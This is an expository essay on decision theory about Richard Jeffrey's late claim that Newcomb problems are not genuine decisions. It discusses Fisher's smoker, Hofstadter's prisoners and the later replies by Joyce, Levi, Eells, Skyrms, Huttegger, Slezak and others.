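Jeffrey describes C as whatever promotes smoking and cancer, but his account does not depend on that causal description. He compares the bad variant of Fisher's gene to the "malaria vector" before 1898, when the term stood for something unknown that turned out to be the anopheles mosquito. If biologists found the gene, they could describe C in purely chemical terms. The description would not have to mention that you regard C as a cause, which would show instead in the constancy of your probabilities given C and given ¬C.

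### Why quitting is not an option

Given these numbers, your probability of continuing to smoke can never fall below .5 or rise above .9, because it is an average of those two values. You therefore cannot become sure that you will quit, or that you will continue. For Jeffrey, an option is an act whose probability you think you can bring close to 1 by choosing it, so neither act is an option. Instead, you have a "mixed act", a kind of gamble in which you continue with odds of either 9:1 or 1:1. Your genes determined which gamble it is before you began to deliberate, and "you yourself are the chance mechanism". Jeffrey remarks that his scepticism about Newcomb problems fits Aristotle's line that no one chooses to have sacked Troy.

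Jeffrey thinks that anyone who has "quit" several times will recognise this, though it may sound like science fiction. He counts himself among those people, and he opened his last book by saying that he was dying of "a surfeit of Pall Malls". You resolve to stop, give in, and resolve again, and the odds describe how that struggle tends to turn out. He finds it strange that you would have precise information about DNA's influence on such things, as you do in Fisher's story, but not that the influence exists. In ordinary deliberation you have no use for such information, because your act screens it off.

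Boxes seem different because surely you can reach out and take one or both as you please, and Jeffrey traces the oddity of Newcomb's problem to this apparent freedom. Both acts are really open to you only if no hidden state has already committed you to fixed odds of performing them. The ease of reaching doesn't show that they are open, because you would reach just as easily if a hidden state had committed you. In 1983, Jeffrey had already called the puzzle "a secular, sci-fi successor to the problems of predestination" (quoted in Slezak 2005, *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*).

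But the smoker's case does not fully carry over. In the urn model your probability of taking both boxes can get as close to 1 or 0 as you like, so Jeffrey cannot say that certainty is out of reach. He has to say instead that you reach it in the wrong way, by forming an opinion about the urn and so discovering what you will do. He admits that ordinary deliberation can be like this too, since "What do I really want to do?" is often a question about what sort of person you are. The difference, he says, is that in a Newcomb problem the answer is also evidence about the state of the world, and not because of anything your act will bring about. This difference shows that your act is a symptom, but it does not obviously show that you have no choice.

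### Preferring what you cannot choose

Jeffrey also seems to give two verdicts on the smoker. He first says there is much to be said for judging quitting preferable, as the better news, precisely because quitting and continuing are not options. But in his conclusion he says that a smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis would be foolish to quit or try to quit, and that "continuing would be the wiser move", even though he has just said that there is "no decision left for you to make".

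There is nothing wrong with having a preference about something you cannot choose, such as the weather. But if preference goes by desirability, the smoker with P(C) = .3 prefers quitting to continuing, by 92.6 to 90.8. Continuing is better given the bad variant and better given the good one, but concluding that it is better overall requires the two-boxers' dominance reasoning, which Jeffrey's logic does not support. His logic does support the weaker inference that if smoking with the bad variant and smoking with the good variant are each preferable to some single proposition, then smoking is preferable to it too, because des(A) is an average of their desirabilities. This does not show that smoking is preferable to quitting, because smoking with the bad variant has a desirability of only 80.2, well below the 92.6 for quitting.

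Perhaps he means only that you would prefer to continue if you knew your genotype. That would fit the rest of the chapter, and he does describe continuing as the outcome you prefer from whichever gamble you face, but it does not explain why he warns against trying to quit. If you can choose whether to try, you have a decision, and it is a Newcomb problem if the gene also influences who tries. If you cannot choose, there is no point in calling the attempt foolish. Jeffrey seems to have remained sympathetic to the causal theorists even after he gave up the claim that there was an act to recommend.

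### Hofstadter's prisoners

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that two prisoners who reason alike should both stay silent. Their reasoning will lead them to the same act, he argued, so each should reason their way to the act that is best when both perform it. Jeffrey calls the prisoners Alma and Boris, and takes up Hofstadter's comparison with two bright children who work separately on the same sum and each expect the other to get the same answer.

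To keep the parallel simple, Jeffrey asks the children only whether a number is odd or even. Suppose each gets such questions right nine times in ten, and Alma starts with no idea of the answer. The probability that Boris will say "even" is then .82 if she says "even" and .18 if she says "odd", so β is .64. Now suppose she has worked on the problem and is 99% sure that the number is even. The probability that Boris will say "even" is about .90 if she does too, and still about .83 if she says "odd", because she has probably just made a slip, which doesn't affect his answer. So β has fallen to about .07. With utilities of 0, 1, 10 and 11, which Jeffrey takes to be typical for the dilemma, confessing and staying silent are equally desirable when β is .1, and Alma's β is now below that.

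According to Jeffrey, Hofstadter's mistake was to treat the correlation as if it would survive Alma's reasoning. A two-boxer would agree and add that Alma should confess, but Jeffrey refuses to add this. He says her trouble is not indecision but "ignorance of which allele is moving her", borrowing "allele", the word for a gene variant, from the smoker's case. This is harder to accept for Alma than for the smoker. The children's deep state is the correct answer to a problem, and people who work out an answer are not usually finding out what has been moving them. If Alma can come to see that confessing is better, and confess for that reason, she appears to be deciding.

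### The staircase and the renunciation

Jeffrey ends by comparing Newcomb problems to the staircase in M. C. Escher's lithograph *Ascending and Descending* (1960), on which people keep climbing and arrive back where they started. Each step looks sound, but no such staircase could exist. Similarly, it seems possible that your act is evidence of a hidden state, that this state already affects what you care about, and that you are free to choose the act. Jeffrey denies that these can all be true at once. Slezak later developed the comparison into his own diagnosis of Newcomb problems.

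Jeffrey's comparison with Escher's staircase is stronger than his arguments support. The staircase is geometrically impossible, but the urn is possible, and Fisher's hypothesis about the gene could have been true. Jeffrey gives a consistent set of probabilities for both cases. They can therefore be impossible only as decisions, and that depends on his account of what a decision is.

In the note on the staircase he takes back his earlier work, in which he had "accepted Newcomb problems as decision problems" and the two-box solutions as correct. This lets him return to the theory of 1965. If Newcomb problems are "excluded as bogus", then p and p' stay constant in every genuine decision, and so does the desirability of each act, so you need only choose the act with the highest desirability. He no longer needs ratifiability or causal weights. The causal theory he says he likes best is one that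 Skyrms published in 1980, in which you work out an act's desirability on each causal hypothesis and average the results using your probabilities for the hypotheses. For Fisher's smoker that gives .3 × 4.2 + .7 × 4.96, a margin of about 4.7 in favour of continuing. An evidential theorist who takes one box would tell the same smoker to quit, by a margin of 1.8. Jeffrey now thinks that both theories are being used to advise someone who has nothing to decide.

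If a genuine decision is by definition one in which p and p' stay constant, the gain is smaller than it looks, because it follows almost immediately that desirability stays constant too. The claim is worth more only if the definition covers the situations people ordinarily regard as decisions, and it is doubtful that it covers the reluctant runner. The definition also doesn't help the person in front of the boxes, who will end up taking either one or both. Desirability still ranks the two acts as news, but Jeffrey no longer offers that ranking, or any other, as a reason to take one box or two.

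## Replies and rival diagnoses since 2004

In 2007 James Joyce replied to Jeffrey's final view in "Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?" He answers that they are, and that they refute evidential decision theory.

Joyce reads Jeffrey as claiming that people in Newcomb problems know too much about how their acts correlate with the state of the world to regard their choices as causes of what happens, and so cannot see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce objects that Jeffrey overlooks how unusual people's beliefs about their own present acts are. He argues that people can create new evidence about what they will do while they deliberate, and that this evidence can outweigh any correlation they knew of beforehand.

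### Evidence you make yourself

Suppose that nine in ten people like you take only one box. You should then be 90% confident that a stranger from this group will take only one box. But in your own case, you also think you will do whatever you decide. If you become convinced that you have decided on both boxes, you have excellent evidence that you will take both, and the figures for other people no longer matter. Joyce took this idea from the philosopher David Velleman, who calls it "epistemic freedom". You can believe something without risk of error when believing it would make it true.

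In a 2002 article, Joyce describes deliberation as a process in which you grow more confident that you will decide on an act as the act comes to look better. Once you are certain, you have decided. Your confidence fits your evidence at every stage because the confidence is itself part of the evidence. In 2007 he drew from this a thesis he calls evidential autonomy, which Liu and Price quote in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). It holds that a rational agent who is still deliberating may "legitimately ignore any evidence" about what she is likely to do.

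This conflicts with the third step of Jeffrey's argument, in which your probabilities for the act given the deep state and given its absence (a and a') stay constant. For Fisher's smoker, that constancy keeps the probability of continuing between .5 and .9. If the smoker may ignore this evidence, the probability can rise to 1 or fall to 0, so both continuing and quitting are options after all.

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) distinguishes two ways of revising your beliefs as your act probabilities change. "Free" updating holds fixed the probability of the state given each act. "Constrained" updating, which Jeffrey uses, holds fixed the probability of each act given the state. The table illustrates both with a case Joyce does not discuss there, Fisher's smoker, who starts with a .62 probability of continuing.

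| | Start | Free updating, 99% sure of continuing | Constrained updating, as sure of continuing as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing | .62 | .99 | .9 |
| Probability of the bad variant | .3 | .43 | 1 |
| a and a' | .9 and .5 | .998 and .984 | .9 and .5 |
| p and p' | .093 and .025 | .093 and .025 | .2 and .2 |
| More desirable act | Quitting, by 1.8 | Quitting, by 1.8 | Continuing, by 4.2 |

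Under free updating, p and p' stay constant while the probability of the act changes, so the smoker passes Jeffrey's own test for facing a decision. Quitting has the higher desirability throughout, but the causal rule favours continuing by more than 4. The smoker's choice is therefore the kind of case Joyce needs, a genuine decision on which the two theories disagree.

Jeffrey could reply that someone whose p and p' stay constant is treating smoking as a cause of cancer, whatever they say about Fisher's gene, because this constancy is his test for causal belief. Joyce can reject the test, because he thinks causal beliefs are a separate ingredient and someone can hold p and p' fixed while denying that smoking does any harm. They then disagree about whether causal belief consists in this rigidity, and Jeffrey had not shown that it does.

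Joyce was unsure which kind of updating is right. He associates the free kind with a libertarian view of free will and the constrained kind with a compatibilist view, on which your acts can be free even though they are partly effects of your condition. In his main example, a brain lesion makes people more willing to shoot a tyrant but also makes them miss. He leaned towards the constrained kind here, but said he had "no principled argument" against the free kind. Constrained deliberation ends with a .4 probability of shooting, at which point shooting and refraining have equal causal utility and you may pick either. So on Joyce's view you can face a decision even if you cannot bring either act's probability close to 1, which Jeffrey had required of an option.

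This does not help the smoker, for whom the two acts never tie on the causal rule. A smoker who updates in the constrained way and keeps moving towards the better act becomes certain of having the bad variant merely by noticing that continuing is better (last column of the table). Jeffrey has some reason to deny that this is deliberation, so Joyce's reply to him seems to need free updating.

The reply is also limited, as Joyce states in a footnote, because evidential autonomy covers only acts that you are deliberating about now and whose performance depends entirely on that deliberation. Reaching for one box or two meets this condition, but quitting smoking doesn't, because it also depends on later decisions, such as whether to keep the resolution next week. Jeffrey's experience of having "quit" several times is therefore compatible with Joyce's reply, but it gives little support to the claim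 that you cannot choose between the boxes.

In a later essay, Joyce also defined Newcomb problems more strictly. According to Gallow's review of the collection that contains the essay, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, the first condition is that you are certain that you will perform an act if and only if you were earlier in a corresponding brain state. In Jeffrey's symbols, a is 1 and a' is 0. If the predictor reads that state with 60% reliability, p is always .6 and p' is always .4, so the problem passes Jeffrey's test. He can exclude it only by requiring that none of these probabilities be 0 or 1.

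### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Jeffrey and Joyce both assume that you can have a probability for an act while you are deciding whether to perform it. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied this, saying that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If Levi was right, Jeffrey could not state his argument, because it uses a kinematical map that shows how act probabilities change during deliberation.

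One reason for Levi's view goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. Suppose someone offers you $50 if you take both boxes. Your response cannot show how likely you think you are to take both, because the offer makes taking both worth $50 more. Joyce replied that this makes act probabilities hard to measure but doesn't make them incoherent.

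Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts a growing intention as a kind of belief about what you will do. Ramsey and Levi count it as an intention, and allow a belief only once the intention has formed. Both sides agree that you do not find out what you will do by weighing evidence about yourself. Liu and Price trace this to what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider the weather, not your state of mind. Similarly, when asked what you are going to do, you consider what would be best. They therefore think Joyce's thesis that a deliberating agent may set the evidence aside is too weak, because the agent has already done so.

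They also doubt that self-fulfilment explains this. Suppose a coin has "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up makes itself true, but if you know the coin is biased, you should still use that evidence before the toss.

On this reading, Jeffrey is closer to Joyce than he seems. Like Joyce, Jeffrey said that a decision-maker treats act probabilities as inputs that drive other probabilities. But Jeffrey concludes that you can no longer take this view of yourself once you learn that a hidden state inclines you to one act, whereas Joyce thinks you take it whenever you deliberate.

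Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, argued that Joyce's and Levi's positions are distinct, and the difference is hard to dismiss as one of wording. For example, Tamsin is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading, and someone reliable tells her that she will go to bed. On Joyce's account, she can believe this and still sensibly deliberate, because the evidence does not bind her. On an account like Levi's, she cannot, because something is an option for her only if her beliefs leave it open.

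Fernandes also objects to the idea that you may believe whatever would be true if you believed it. Carlo, a child, knows that his mother will buy him whatever he believes he will get for Christmas. If he came to believe that he would get a toy bear, he would be right and would have evidence for it. But he has no evidence for it now, so he is not justified in forming the belief. Likewise, knowing that you would make a certain decision if you believed you would make it does not by itself justify that belief.

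In another of Fernandes's cases, Raamy is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim into a certain river, he would do it. But the river is full of crocodiles, and he is too frightened to form the belief. Swimming does not seem open to him, even though the belief would fulfil itself. Joyce therefore has to assume that you can form either belief, and Fernandes argues that this amounts to assuming that you can decide either way. Jeffrey denies that Fisher's smoker has this ability. Joyce's appeal to self-fulfilling beliefs cannot establish it, although there is less reason to doubt it in the case of the boxes.

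Fernandes prefers to explain why people seem free partly by their ignorance, since their evidence leaves open what they will decide. By that standard the smoker, whose probability of continuing to smoke stays between .5 and .9, is ignorant enough to deliberate. But Fernandes is explaining why people seem free, and Jeffrey could grant that the smoker seems to have a choice.

### Does deliberation remove the correlation?

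Joyce needs the correlation between act and state to survive deliberation. If β falls to zero, taking both boxes has the higher desirability, and the problem is no longer a counterexample to evidential decision theory. Jeffrey had hoped for this in 1981, and Ellery Eells explained why it might happen.

Suppose you felt a tickle in your little finger whenever the predictor had filled the opaque box, and only then. Once you had checked for the tickle, you would learn nothing more about the box from your choice. Real predictors do not cause such tickles, but Eells thought that a rational person always has a substitute, the metatickle, which is their knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument, which begins with T, a full description of your beliefs and desires.

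1. The deep state C can influence a rational act only through beliefs and desires, so P(A|T & C) = P(A|T & ¬C).
2. You know your beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1 and therefore P(A|C) = P(A|¬C).
3. Independence is symmetrical, so P(C|A) = P(C|¬A).
4. If only C connects your act with the plain state B, then P(B|A) = P(B|¬A).

On the second line, a = a'. Eells therefore rejects the same step of Jeffrey's argument as Joyce does, but for Eells p and p' become equal, whereas under free updating they remain different.

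Brian Skyrms asked whether a deliberator would get that far. In his model, you move towards whichever act currently has the higher desirability, and β shrinks to zero only as you approach certainty about either act. Someone who starts undecided therefore stalls just short of one-boxing. In Jeffrey's urn, this happens when the probability of two-boxing is 1/999. Skyrms, as quoted by Huttegger, describes the stalled deliberator as "almost sure that one box is the way to go".

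In the urn example, the acts are equally desirable at a second point, 998/999. Only someone who starts above that point goes on to take both boxes. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the two points would be 1/9 and 8/9.

Eells replied that people are often in a hurry and will not put up with indecision. But Huttegger points out that urgency is not part of the evidential theory. It is also unclear why urgency should lead someone to take two boxes rather than one.

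Huttegger changes Skyrms's other assumption, that β shrinks only as you become sure of your act. At the point where Skyrms's deliberator stops, the acts are equally desirable but still correlated with the prediction, so there may be more to learn by thinking. Huttegger therefore lets β keep shrinking even when your act probability is not moving. You may lean towards one box at first, but once β drops below .001, taking both boxes becomes more desirable, and you end up certain of doing so. This happens from any undecided starting point, and the exact speed at which β shrinks does not matter.

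In the urn example, β can shrink toward zero while you remain undecided. Suppose you come to estimate that half the tickets are "2", with a standard deviation of .01. Then β is .0004, and taking both boxes is $600 better even though your probability of doing so is still 1/2. But if a random draw determines your act, learning that two boxes are better cannot raise your probability of taking them, so Huttegger's argument also requires that your evaluation control what you do.

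Huttegger recognises this condition and calls it integrity. It holds when your choice depends only on your beliefs, your desires and the decision rule you accept. It fails if you think the predictor knows something about how you choose that you cannot discover by reflection. β may then stay too high, and deliberation may end in one-boxing. David Lewis had raised a similar objection to Eells, arguing that a decision theory should also advise people who do not fully know their own minds. Huttegger answers that one should compare the theories at their best, applied to agents who can supply the information the theories require.

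Jeffrey's smoker falls under this exception. If the bad variant makes continuing nine times as likely as quitting, whatever the smoker concludes, then something besides the smoker's reasons is determining what the smoker does. Huttegger describes such a person as "of two minds", which is close to Jeffrey's description of the smoker as a chance mechanism. But Jeffrey concludes that the smoker has no decision to make, while Huttegger concludes only that the smoker does not expect to be fully effective as an agent. Jeffrey also extends his verdict to everyone in a Newcomb problem, including people who do act with integrity. For them, Huttegger's model supports the position Jeffrey held in 1981.

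With Nozick's prizes, though, the exception is wider than it sounds. One box remains more desirable as long as β is above .001, so the predictor needs very little information about you that you will never discover by reflection. Most people would admit that a good psychologist might have that much.

Khan shows that the two theories do not agree on every problem. Death, who reliably predicts people's movements, will be waiting for Tereza in either Damascus or Aleppo. She is in Damascus, survival is worth 10 units of utility, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. If each of her conditional probabilities moves halfway towards the other, an evidential deliberator who believes that Death is 99% reliable becomes certain of staying. A causal deliberator of the kind Joyce describes ends up with a .474 probability of fleeing. The evidential deliberator reaches that figure only on a specially chosen path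 of deliberation. So even if deliberation removes the correlation, it does not always make Jeffrey's original rule agree with the causal one.

### Other reasons to doubt the problem

Slezak agrees with Jeffrey that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision problem, but he thinks the fault is a hidden self-reference. In his view, the predictor just reflects your own decision, so you are playing a prisoner's dilemma against yourself. You try to choose the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and the predictor predicts whatever you choose. To succeed, you would have to choose the opposite of whatever you choose, which has the same form as the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

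However, Nozick's story does not require you to choose the opposite of the prediction. A two-boxer may wish that the predictor had expected one box, but can take both without contradiction and find $1,000. Slezak also thinks that comparing the problem to cases like Fisher's gene has misled people, because those cases have ordinary causes and the predictor's success is supposed to be inexplicable. Jeffrey's argument relies on that comparison. But Slezak describes a laboratory version of the problem in which electrodes detect a choice about 400 milliseconds before the subject is conscious of making it. If that would work, the predictor's success would have an ordinary cause in the brain, and the problem could be staged, unlike a staircase that nobody could build.

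José Luis Bermúdez, whose view Gallow reports, raises a more modest doubt. He reserves the name "Newcomb problem" for cases in which the evidential and causal theories give different advice, and denies that realistic cases are like that. In real life, he argues, you can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before you choose, so you will learn nothing new about it from your act. Eells made a similar argument, but to defend evidential decision theory rather than to deny that Newcomb problems exist. Unlike Jeffrey, who denies that Newcomb problems are decisions, Bermúdez accepts that people make genuine decisions in these realistic cases.

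Gallow suggests voting as a possible counterexample. Going to the polls is evidence that people like you are going too, and so that your candidate will win, although your own vote will almost certainly make no difference. Bermúdez would have to say that a voter can learn enough beforehand to make the act uninformative. The example is awkward for Jeffrey in another way, because he would have to deny that someone who treats their own turnout as a sign of other people's is deciding whether to vote.
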